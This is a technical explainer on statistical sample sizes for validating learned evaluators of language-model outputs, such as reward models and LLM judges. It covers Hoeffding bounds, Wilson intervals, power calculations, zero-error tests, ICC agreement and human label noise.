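# How many labelled comparisons are needed to trust a learned evaluator of model outputs

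## Learned evaluators, labelled comparisons and two ways to bound their error

A learned evaluator is a model that scores or ranks the outputs of other models. Developers of language models use such evaluators because human judgement of free text is slow and expensive. A developer who trains a model on millions of its own answers, or who wants the best of sixteen candidate answers to every question, cannot ask a person each time. Instead, people check the evaluator by labelling a limited number of outputs, and the developer counts how often it agrees with them. How much that count establishes about the unlabelled outputs depends on how many labels there are and how the developer obtained them.

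### What an evaluator returns

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number that is higher for better responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists its uses, mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an algorithm adjusts a language model, called the policy, to produce responses with higher scores. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several candidate answers.

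A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions in its prompt, and it outputs text. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) represent the output of such text-generating evaluators as a critique paired with a verdict of A or B. They point out that, because there are only two possible verdicts, an evaluator can reach the right one after an unreliable critique. A count of agreements covers only the verdicts, so it does not show whether the critiques are reliable.

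A trained classifier returns a category or its probability, such as the probability that a response is harmful. Given two responses, it ranks the one with the lower probability of harm first.

These kinds of evaluator overlap. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators on Chinese legal questions and sorted them into prompted general models, models fine-tuned to write judgements, and models fine-tuned to output a score. The best general model picked the better response in 86.85% of pairs, and the best score-output model did so in 78.14%. Several current general models scored close to 80%.

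Each kind of evaluator chooses one response from a pair, and an error is a choice that differs from the label. Judges are sensitive to the order in which the two responses appear, so Huang and colleagues ran each pair twice with the order swapped and averaged the results. A judge whose verdict flips with the order therefore gets half a point. Evaluations also need a rule for ties. *SESSE* (2026), which describes a judge that compares responses in structured steps, reports accuracy only for pairs on which the judge picks a response. With Gemini Flash Lite, that accuracy was 82.0%, and 2.6% of pairs were tied. Counting the ties as errors would lower it to 79.9%.

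### The Bradley–Terry model

A labelled comparison is a prompt with two responses and a human label that marks the better one. Reward models usually learn from such comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that every response has a hidden quality score. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The model sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

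P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so a score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of log(1 + e^(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))) over the comparisons. A pair contributes 0.13 to this loss if the reward model scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen output 2 points below.

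The formula depends only on differences between scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

If r(x, A) is larger than r(x, B), the yes-or-no prediction is A. This discards the size of the difference, so predicted probabilities of 51% and 99% for A both become a prediction of A.

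Real preferences may not follow the model. Pukdee and colleagues show that it fits if and only if the odds of A over B equal a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each response. This is a strong condition because it forces odds to multiply. If people favour A over B by two to one and B over C by two to one, they must favour A over C by four to one. Where people violate this, training recovers the closest approximation the model allows, with closeness averaged over the pairs in the data. A false assumption about preferences does not affect how errors are counted, because the reward model still ranks the two responses in each comparison, and that ranking either matches the label or does not.

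### Three errors and a guarantee

In a hypothetical example with typical numbers, a developer fits a reward model to 60,000 labelled comparisons (the size of the training mixture in Li and colleagues' experiments) and then checks it on 1,000 others. The model's choice matches the label on 800 of them.

The evaluator's *training error* is the share of the 60,000 training comparisons on which it disagrees with the label. If it disagrees on 6,000, its training error is 10%. Its *held-out error* is the same share on the 1,000 held-out comparisons, which the developer used neither to train the evaluator nor to choose it. If it disagrees on 200 of these, its held-out error is 20%. It is easy to break the rule against using held-out comparisons to choose the evaluator. To keep selection and testing separate, *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) set aside 588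 pairs from one benchmark for selection, 1,234 for calibration and 1,163 for testing, and ran each tuned component once on the test inputs, with the labels withheld.

The *population error*, which nobody can observe, is the reward model's error over the whole distribution the comparisons come from. The *generalisation gap* is the population error minus the training error. If the training error were 10% and the population error 20%, the gap would be 10 points.

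The held-out error of a fixed evaluator is an unbiased estimate of its population error, which means it is right on average over many possible samples (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). A developer, however, has only one sample. If the population error were exactly 20%, about 95% of samples of 1,000 comparisons would contain between 175 and 225 disagreements. A guarantee therefore needs two numbers. The *tolerance*, ε, is the largest acceptable distance between measured and population error. The *failure probability*, δ, is the chance of drawing a sample for which the guarantee is false, and is separate from the evaluator's own error rate. With ε at 5 points and δ at 5%, the guarantee for the running example is that the reward model's population error lies between 15% and 25%, and the method used to get this range is wrong for at most one sample in twenty.

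All of this assumes that the comparisons are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none influences the others. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his framework and rests every result on it. Evaluator test sets often don't fully satisfy it. For example, MT-Bench has 3,300 human votes, but they concern 80 questions and come from 65 annotators, according to *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026).

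### Fresh labels or training labels

A *test-set bound* treats the evaluator as a fixed object and uses fresh labels. Langford models each held-out comparison as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with a probability equal to the population error. The number of errors then follows the binomial distribution, whatever the evaluator is made of. In symbols, for every evaluator f,

Pr( |population error of f − held-out error of f| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

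where the probability is over the draw of the held-out set. An eight-billion-parameter reward model and the rule "pick the longer response" get the same worst-case ε from the same number of labels. Apart from i.i.d. sampling, Langford's only requirement is that whoever builds the evaluator commits to it without knowledge of the test examples. For a language-model judge the prompt is part of the evaluator, so a developer who rewords the prompt after reading the held-out mistakes has a new evaluator and a used test set.

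The same formula does not apply to the 60,000 training comparisons, even though they are already labelled and there are sixty times as many of them as test comparisons. An evaluator that stores every training comparison with its label and guesses at random on anything else has zero training error but a population error of about one half. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) explains why the formula fails here. The test-set argument shows that misleading samples are rare for each individual function, but it does not identify those samples. Training picks the function after looking at the sample, so it may well pick one for which that sample is misleading.

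Suppose 1,024 evaluators each judge 10 comparisons by tossing coins. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, but the chance that at least one does is 63%. If one does, a training procedure that keeps the best performer will select an evaluator with zero training error that is only guessing.

A *training-set bound* has to rule this out for every function the training could have chosen, all at once. The words "for every f" move inside the probability:

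Pr( for every f in the class, population error of f − training error of f ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Nagarajan calls this uniform convergence. An example of Langford's shows how it widens the error interval. A weather classifier that always predicts "no rain" errs on 38 days out of 100, and the failure probability δ is 10%. If the 100 days are fresh, a simple bound places the population error between 26% and 50%. If they are training data, and someone reserved a tenth of δ for this classifier before seeing them, the interval widens to between 22% and 54%. A tenth is a large share for one classifier, and neural-network training chooses from a continuum of functions. Measuring how rich that continuum is requires other tools, such as Rademacher complexity, which gauges how well a class of functions can match random labels.

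There are still reasons to want a training-set bound. Labels held out for testing can't be used to train the evaluator, and Langford notes that for some combinations of problem and learning algorithm, training on those extra examples would reduce the error from 50% to zero. Nagarajan adds that a held-out test doesn't explain why the training worked, though someone who only needs to know how far to trust one finished evaluator doesn't need that explanation.

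### How large published test sets are

The running example's 1,000 comparisons are close to the number researchers use. *SESSE* reports all its results on 1,000 held-out pairs, drawn at random from the 2,985 in the first RewardBench. The table compares that benchmark with four others, using figures from Huang and colleagues, Malik and colleagues, Frick and colleagues' *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

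| Test set | Size | Basis of the labels | Size given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | known right answers and earlier datasets, with hand checks | Frick and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with one correct and three wrong responses | mixed: agreement between language models, automatic verifiers, manual checks | Malik and colleagues |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs | votes of the users who wrote the prompts | *Diffusion Reward Models* |
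| JudgeBench | 620 pairs | factual and logical correctness | *Diffusion Reward Models* |
| LegalRewardBench | 1,331 pairs | rubric-based scores that an annotator confirmed | Huang and colleagues |

Total benchmark sizes overstate the evidence for claims about individual domains. LegalRewardBench has only 124 pairs on legal writing, and the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 has 183 prompts. Splitting prompts into pairs also does not add evidence in proportion to the number of pairs. RewardBench 2 has 1,763 prompts without its Ties domain, where several answers can be correct. Comparing each correct response with its three wrong ones makes 5,289 pairs, but the three pairs from each prompt are not independent because they share the same correct response.

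### What to settle before computing a number

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, observes that developers often validate an evaluator on a convenience sample of expert ratings and seldom justify the sample's size. It is hard to justify a sample size without first deciding what the sample is for.

An evaluator's error depends on whose labels count as correct, so that has to be settled first. *JudgeProfile* (2026) separates recorded human preferences from reference choices supplied by a benchmark, and the two can differ. In the factuality domain of RewardBench 2, the label comes from two language models that agree on whether a response is accurate, with spot checks by the researchers, so an error of 20% there measures disagreement with those two models. According to *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, each pair in the PKU safety dataset has two human labels, one for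 the safer response and one for the more helpful, so a single evaluator has a different population error for each label.

The distribution of the comparisons matters as much as their number. Huang and colleagues kept a pair only if the automatic scores of its two responses differed by at least 10% and a human annotator confirmed the ranking. Their accuracies therefore apply to fairly clear cases, and a developer whose policy produces pairs of nearly equal quality should expect lower accuracy. The mix of topics also affects the result. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model on RewardBench 2, averages 84.7% over the five domains that Malik and colleagues score by plain accuracy if each domain counts equally. If the domains are weighted by their number of prompts, the same verdicts average 89.2%. Both figures are valid, but they estimate accuracy over different populations, so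 collecting more labels would not make them agree.

Agreement with the labels is the wrong measurement for some decisions. A developer who picks a reward model for RLHF by its accuracy could measure that accuracy perfectly and still choose badly. Frick and colleagues found that, among top reward models, a higher score on the first RewardBench was associated with worse policies after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model built on a different model family from the policy can badly degrade the result, whatever its benchmark score.

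Where agreement is the right measurement, the tolerance needed depends on the decision. The running example has a held-out error of 20%, and guessing gives 50%, so a tolerance of just under 30 points is enough to show that it beats guessing. But to choose between the two best evaluators on LegalRewardBench, whose accuracies are 86.85% and 85.01%, a developer who measures each separately needs a tolerance below one point.

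## How many comparisons one fixed evaluator needs

If held-out comparisons are drawn independently from the same population, the number a fixed evaluator gets wrong follows a binomial distribution. This determines how many comparisons are needed for a given tolerance. Estimating accuracy to within 5 points, showing that accuracy exceeds 80%, and ruling out a rare error each require a different number of comparisons.

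### Hoeffding's inequality

Let X equal 1 if the evaluator disagrees with the label on a comparison and 0 if it agrees. Let p be the population error and p̂ the held-out error, which is the average of X over n held-out comparisons. The developer wants n to be large enough that p̂ is within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ.

Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, gives such an n without any knowledge of p. The proof starts from Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and averages m reaches a level t with probability at most m/t. Applied to e^(λn(p̂ − p)), for any positive number λ, this gives

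Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · E[e^(λn(p̂ − p))],

where E stands for the average over possible samples. Now n(p̂ − p) is a sum of n terms of the form X − p. If the comparisons are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and the last factor becomes E[e^(λ(X − p))] multiplied by itself n times. Without independence this step fails. *RoPoLL* (2026), which analyses panels of language-model judges, therefore replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Chebyshev's where the judges' errors may be correlated. Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance, and it is weaker. For a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 5% it gives 2,000 comparisons even when they are uncorrelated.

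To finish the proof, Hoeffding showed that E[e^(λ(X − p))] is at most e^(λ²/8) for any variable between 0 and 1. The constant reflects the worst possible spread: a yes-or-no variable has variance p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4 and reaches that value at p = 1/2. The whole bound is now e^(−λnε + nλ²/8). It is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so

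Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is no larger than δ when

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ at 5%, ln(2/δ) is 3.689, so a tolerance of 5 points requires 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8 comparisons, which rounds up to 738.

The count is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε quadruples it. Extra confidence requires far fewer additional comparisons. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the count from 738 to 1,060, and lowering it to 0.1% raises the count to 1,521.

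### The normal approximation

The central limit theorem offers a smaller count. It implies that over many samples p̂ follows approximately a normal distribution around p, with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). A normal variable lands within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the developer can set 1.96 standard deviations equal to ε and solve:

n ≈ 1.96² · p(1 − p) / ε².

The formula requires a guess at p. The table uses δ = 5% and compares Hoeffding's count with the normal count for an evaluator that is 80% accurate and for one that picks at random.

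| Tolerance | Hoeffding, any accuracy | Normal, 50% accuracy | Normal, 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 738 | 385 | 246 |
| ±3 points | 2,050 | 1,068 | 683 |
| ±1 point | 18,445 | 9,604 | 6,147 |

Hoeffding's counts are three times those in the last column, for two reasons. First, Hoeffding's bound assumes a variance of 0.25, while the variance at 80% accuracy is 0.16, which accounts for a factor of 1.56. Second, the bound holds at every n, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.92. A normal variable has a 5% chance of falling more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean, but the bound's exponential formula only guarantees that the chance is at most 29%. The formula gives 5% at 2.72 standard deviations, and because the count grows with the square of the distance, going from 1.96 to 2.72 multiplies it by 1.92.

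Hoeffding's count is very conservative. With 738 comparisons, it allows a 5% chance that an evaluator's measured error rate differs from its true error rate by more than 5 percentage points. The actual chance is about 0.7% for an evaluator that guesses and less than 0.1% for one that is 80% accurate.

The normal count has the opposite weakness when errors are rare. For an evaluator that is 99% accurate, the formula gives 16 comparisons for a tolerance of 5 points. Such an evaluator makes no mistakes in 85% of samples of 16, but an evaluator that is 93% accurate is also quite likely to make none. A wrong guess at p matters less in the middle of the range. If a developer plans for an accuracy of 80% and it turns out to be 70%, 246 comparisons give a margin of 5.7 points instead of 5.

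Whether a factor of three matters depends on who does the labelling. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a cost example for medical texts that assumes five minutes per label and $500 per hour of an expert's time, so 246 labels cost $10,250 and 738 cost $30,750. A tolerance of one percentage point would cost about $256,000 even with the count from the normal approximation.

By the same formula, an evaluator with 80% accuracy has a margin of 1.4 points on the 2,985 pairs of the first RewardBench, 3.1 on the 620 pairs of JudgeBench, and 7.0 on the 124 legal writing pairs in LegalRewardBench. Measuring each of LegalRewardBench's two best evaluators to within 0.92 points, half the difference between them, takes about 5,500 comparisons, four times as many as the benchmark has. Testing both evaluators on the same comparisons with a paired test usually requires fewer.

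### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

Once the developer has collected the labels, they no longer have to guess p and can use the number of agreements to compute a confidence interval for it. A 95% confidence interval has a failure probability of 5%.

The simplest procedure puts the measured accuracy, â, into the normal formula. With n comparisons, the 95% interval for the population accuracy, a, is â ± 1.96·√(â(1 − â)/n). This interval is unreliable when the accuracy is near 0 or 1, because the procedure uses the same few errors to estimate both the accuracy and the spread. If an evaluator gets 20 of 20 right, the estimated spread is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it gets 19 of 20 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

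The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, repairs this by asking of each candidate value a whether the measured accuracy would be surprising if a were the truth. It keeps every a for which

|â − a| ≤ z·√(a(1 − a)/n), with z = 1.96.

The standard deviation now depends on the candidate a and does not vanish when the sample contains no errors. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in a, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

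[ â + z²/(2n) ± z·√( â(1 − â)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The centre of the Wilson interval is slightly closer to 50% than the measured accuracy is, and the interval never extends below 0% or above 100%. It runs from 84% to 100% for an evaluator that is correct on 20 of 20 comparisons, and from 76% to 99% for one that is correct on 19 of 20.

The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the normal approximation. For 800 agreements in 1,000, its lower end is the accuracy at which 800 or more agreements would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the accuracy at which 800 or fewer would have that probability. The interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time at every sample size. Because counts are whole numbers, it usually does so more than 95% of the time and is wider than necessary.

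| Method | 95% interval for the accuracy, 800 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 75.71% to 84.29% |
| Simple normal | 77.52% to 82.48% |
| Wilson | 77.41% to 82.36% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 77.38% to 82.44% |

At this size the choice among the last three hardly matters, but it does matter with 100 labels or fewer, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Because they generated the data, they knew the true accuracy and could count how often each kind of interval contained it. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each one they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They repeated the experiment five times with new random seeds.

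With 100 questions, simple 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data many times and measuring how much the average varies, also contained the true accuracy less often than their stated level. Wilson intervals came close to the stated level even in the smaller datasets. Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

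The 92.5% coverage is an average over all accuracies, including those near 0 and 1, where the simple interval performs worst. With 100 comparisons, a direct binomial calculation gives coverage of 93.3% at a true accuracy of 80%. At a true accuracy of 98%, coverage falls to about 87%, mainly because 13% of samples contain no errors and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval initially assumes that every accuracy is equally likely, then updates on the data. For 800 correct answers out of 1,000, the two intervals agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point. The Bayesian method had an advantage in the main experiment because the simulated accuracies came from the distribution it assumes. When the researchers changed that distribution, the Bayesian interval's coverage generally did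 not fall below that of the simple normal method. They accept that the simple method works with thousands of examples, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse at that size, so using them avoids having to judge whether a sample is large enough.

### Showing that an evaluator clears a bar

A developer often wants a decision more than an estimate. Suppose company policy allows an evaluator to be used only if its accuracy is above 80%. The developer believes the evaluator is about 85% accurate and wants a test that is likely to show its accuracy is above 80%.

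Such a test can go wrong in two ways, and the sample size has to limit both. A *one-sided 5% test* passes an evaluator whose accuracy is exactly 80% at most 5% of the time, and worse evaluators less often still. The *power* of the test is the probability that it passes an evaluator that really is better than the bar, in this case one at 85%. With the normal approximation, 80% power requires

n = [ (1.645·√(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842·√(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 368,

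or about 370 comparisons. The number 1.645 cuts off the top 5% of a normal distribution, and 0.842 cuts off the top 20%. With 370 comparisons the evaluator passes if its held-out accuracy is at least about 83.4%.

At 80% accuracy, 246 comparisons are enough to estimate an evaluator's accuracy to within 5 points, but they are not enough to reliably show that an 85% evaluator is above 80%. The measured accuracy of an 85% evaluator falls below 85% in about half of all samples, so if the developer requires the whole 95% interval to lie above 80%, the evaluator passes only about half the time. The one-sided test is less strict and raises this to 64%.

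The number of comparisons needed depends far more on the distance between the true accuracy and the bar than on anything else in the formula. The table keeps the bar at 80%, the one-sided significance level at 5% and the power at 80%.

| True accuracy | Comparisons required |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 85% | 368 |
| 83% | 1,055 |
| 82% | 2,408 |

Raising the power for the 85% evaluator from 80% to 90% takes 498 comparisons.

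Bowyer and colleagues explain that a test rejects a hypothesised value exactly when the matching confidence interval excludes it. If an evaluator agrees with the labels in 800 of 1,000 comparisons, the highest bar it clears in a one-sided 5% test is therefore the lower limit of the matching interval, 77.8%.

A failed test is weak evidence against an evaluator if the sample was small. With 100 comparisons, an evaluator with 85% accuracy fails to clear the 80% bar about two times in three. Eighteen comparisons are enough to test whether an evaluator beats guessing, if passing requires at least 13 agreements. An evaluator that guesses passes this test 4.8% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy passes 87% of the time.

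### When no errors appear

Some errors have to be rare before an evaluator is usable. A developer might tolerate an evaluator that disagrees with the labels about style in one pair out of five, but not one that prefers instructions for making a weapon to a refusal. A test for the serious error counts only that error, and the developer hopes to see none.

If the true rate of the error is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)^n. To rule out rates above 1% at 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5% when p is 1%:

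n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1.

Ruling out error rates above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 comparisons without an error. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 2,995. The upper limit on the error rate after n comparisons without an error is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

These counts grow in proportion to 1/p, while Hoeffding's grow in proportion to 1/p². A one-sided Hoeffding bound would take 14,979 error-free comparisons to exclude a rate above 1%, fifty times as many. It needs more because Hoeffding's inequality always uses the maximum possible variance, while the variance of a rare error is close to zero.

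The zero-failure test has low power, so it often rejects evaluators that meet the requirement. An evaluator with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, gets through 299 comparisons without an error only 22% of the time. Even an evaluator with a rate of 0.1% fails the test about one time in four. A developer can plan for this by allowing a few errors in a larger sample. One error in 473 comparisons, or two in 628, excludes a rate above 1% at the same confidence.

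The developer has to choose the plan before seeing the labels. If a developer starts with 299 comparisons, finds one error, and then extends the sample to 473, approving the evaluator if no more errors appear, an unacceptable evaluator gets two chances to pass. At a true error rate of exactly 1%, this procedure approves the evaluator 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Error rates for each class

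A classifier that flags harmful outputs can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the harmful ones. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Developers therefore report both *recall* (or sensitivity), the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags, and *specificity*, the share of harmless outputs that it does not flag.

Each rate has its own sample size, and for recall only the labelled harmful outputs count. If a classifier catches 95 of 100 harmful outputs, the Wilson interval for its recall runs from about 89% to 98%, so it could be missing anywhere from 2% to 11% of them. If 1% of all outputs are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains 100 harmful ones on average, but has a nearly even chance of containing fewer. Labelling about 11,700 gives a 95% chance of finding at least 100.

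Labelling only the outputs that the classifier flagged shows how many of them are harmless, but it can't reveal the harmful outputs that the classifier missed. Stratified sampling, which labels more of the outputs likely to be harmful and then reweights the results, can reduce the number of labels needed while still finding harmful outputs the classifier missed.

When 1% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 9,900 harmless ones, so specificity is easy to measure. But a small shortfall in specificity has large effects. A classifier with 95% recall and 99% specificity would flag about 95 harmful outputs in that sample and 99 harmless ones, so more than half its alarms would be false. It would flag 1.94% of all outputs, and a developer who used that share as an estimate of harm would get nearly double the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*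 identifies the same bias in scores from language-model judges and corrects it with a human-labelled calibration set. The correction depends on the judge's two error rates, so uncertainty about them adds uncertainty to the corrected score.

### Rules of thumb

Practitioners commonly work with far fewer labels than these. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise application developers to have a trusted domain expert label 100 to 200 examples for each failure mode that a judge is supposed to detect. A failure mode is one specific way the application goes wrong.

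Only part of this total tests the finished judge. Husain and Shankar put 10 to 20% of the examples in a training set, which can appear in the judge's prompt. They use another 40 to 45% to refine the judge and hold back the remaining 40 to 45%, or between 40 and 90 examples, for one final test. If the judge agrees with 80% of the held-out labels, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 65% to 90% with 40 examples and from 71% to 87% with 90.

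They also suggest including 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in the test portion where possible. This is sensible, because a random sample might contain almost no failures, but it leaves few examples for estimating recall on each class. A judge that catches 27 of 30 failures has a recall between 74% and 97%, and one that catches 45 of 50 has a recall between 79% and 96%. Because the test set is balanced, overall accuracy on it does not estimate accuracy in use, where failures may be much rarer. To estimate that, a developer has to weight the recall on passes and the recall on failures by how often each occurs in real traffic.

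By this arithmetic, the rule supplies enough labels to reject a judge that is close to guessing, and to detect that a revised prompt has broken a judge that used to work. Showing that an 85% accurate judge is above 80% takes about 370 labels, which is more than the rule supplies. With no errors in 40 test examples, the developer can exclude an error rate above 7.2%, and with none in 90, a rate above 3.3%. This many labels may be enough for an application developer who reads the judge's mistakes every week, but probably not for a developer who trains a policy against the evaluator or uses it to block dangerous outputs without human review.

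### Agreement between scores

Some judges grade each response on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and are compared with people who use the same scale. If the human gives a 5, counting exact matches penalises a judge that gives a 4 as much as one that gives a 1. Researchers therefore often measure agreement by the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). They model each rating as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the response, an effect of the rater, and random noise. The ICC is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between responses. It is 1 if the judge and human always give the same score, and 0 if none of the variation comes from those differences.

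In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues (2025) derived a lower bound on the number of annotations needed to estimate an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to a chosen precision. It is a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability of a large error using the average of an exponential of the error, as Hoeffding's proof does. The guarantee is also similar to Hoeffding's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated ICC lies within ε of the population value.

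The assumptions are stronger than Hoeffding's. The pairs of ratings must be independent draws from a normal distribution, the sample must be large enough for the estimated ICC to be approximately normally distributed, and the true ICC must not be close to 1. Ratings from 1 to 5 are not normally distributed, and a developer with 30 expert labels may not have a large enough sample. The researchers say future work could remove these assumptions.

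A bound of this type can be worked out from the textbook standard deviation of the estimate. For one judge and one human it is approximately (1 − ρ²)/√n in large samples, where ρ is the true ICC and n the number of texts that both have rated. Applying the Chernoff argument to a normal variable with that standard deviation gives

n ≥ 2(1 − ρ²)² ln(2/δ) / ε².

At ρ = 0.7 and δ = 5%, a tolerance of 0.1 requires 192 texts and a tolerance of 0.05 requires 768. Using the normal distribution itself instead of the exponential bound lowers these to 100 and 400. As with accuracy, the count falls as agreement improves. For a tolerance of 0.1, the normal version requires 158 texts at ρ = 0.6 and 50 at ρ = 0.8.

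These tolerances are wide compared with the distinctions people draw between judges. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers conventionally describe an ICC below 0.60 as "poor to moderate". Showing that a judge with a true ICC of 0.7 is above 0.6 takes roughly 200 texts, for 80% power in a one-sided 5% test. In *Metric Match*, Unell and colleagues classify judges as above or below thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 using between 5 and 50 human-labelled texts. With 50 randomly chosen texts, the 95% interval around an ICC of 0.7 extends about 0.14 in each direction, so it includes all three thresholds. How much agreement a judge needs also depends on how it is used. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses a judge's scores to supplement human ones, and rejects a judge outright only if its squared correlation with human ratings is below 0.2, a correlation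 of about 0.45.

An ICC depends on the texts as well as the judge. If all the texts are of similar quality, they contribute little variation, and the ICC is low even when the judge's scores stay within half a point of the human's. Adding a few terrible texts to the sample raises the ICC even if the judge doesn't change. A developer who applies an ICC from one collection of texts to a more uniform one will overstate the agreement there, however many texts people labelled in the first.

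## When the human labels disagree or are wrong

The sample sizes above assume that every human label is correct. But annotators sometimes misread a response or miss a false claim in it, and careful annotators can prefer different responses. Mistaken labels lower the measured accuracy of a good evaluator and increase the number of comparisons needed to measure that accuracy. When annotators disagree because their preferences differ, there may be no correct label, and the developer has to redefine what the evaluator should predict.

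### Mistakes and differences of preference

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or slips, and as signal if the task makes annotators draw on their own beliefs and experience. If an annotator prefers a response with a wrong date because they did not check it, a second look can correct the mistake. Other disagreements would remain however much annotators checked. For example, one prompt in the preference dataset MultiPref asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift, and the two responses have 356 and 53 words. People who disagree about that pair differ in how much they want to read.

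In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about the better response and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2 diverged. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes, allowing several per pair. Length and level of detail contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and prompts with more than one valid reading did so in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed in 14% and 24%. Sorting the causes required judgement, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately.

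The labelling procedure also causes some of the disagreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, unanimous judgements of correctness rose from 61% to 75% after the annotation instructions were improved. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points to the effect of forced choices. A rater who finds both answers reasonable still has to pick one, and the record looks the same as a firm opinion. In the paper's experiment with five commercial models judging toxicity, the usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one chosen after allowing for several reasonable answers.

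If preferences differ, the developer can aim for the majority view in a stated population, or for the share of people who prefer each response. The number of labels needed depends on this choice. If 60% of users prefer response A and the evaluator picks A, it matches the majority but agrees with a randomly chosen user only 60% of the time. To measure average agreement with a random user, the developer needs one label per comparison, each from a randomly drawn user. No such label can be wrong, so the 738 comparisons that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a tolerance of 5 points are still enough.

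The majority view is harder to measure because every minority vote acts as a label error. With a 60–40 split, a single label is wrong 40% of the time and the majority of three labels is wrong 35% of the time. Identifying the majority correctly with 95% probability takes about 65 votes on that pair. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also cites earlier findings that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, so choosing the majority view as the target is partly a value judgement.

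*Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains evaluators to predict the whole distribution of human judgements. A basic check of such an evaluator needs only one label per pair. Among the pairs where it predicts that 70% of people prefer A, about 70% of the labels should favour A.

### Random label errors

Now suppose that each comparison does have a correct answer, and that each label is wrong with probability η, whether or not the evaluator is right. An evaluator with true accuracy a matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, so

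observed agreement = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + (1 − 2η)a.

If one label in five is wrong, a perfect evaluator matches only 80% of the labels. One that is right 80% of the time matches 68%, and one that guesses at random matches 50%. The reward model in the running example matched 800 of 1,000 labels, so it could be perfect if a fifth of those labels are wrong.

If the developer knows η, they can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

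a = (observed agreement − η) / (1 − 2η).

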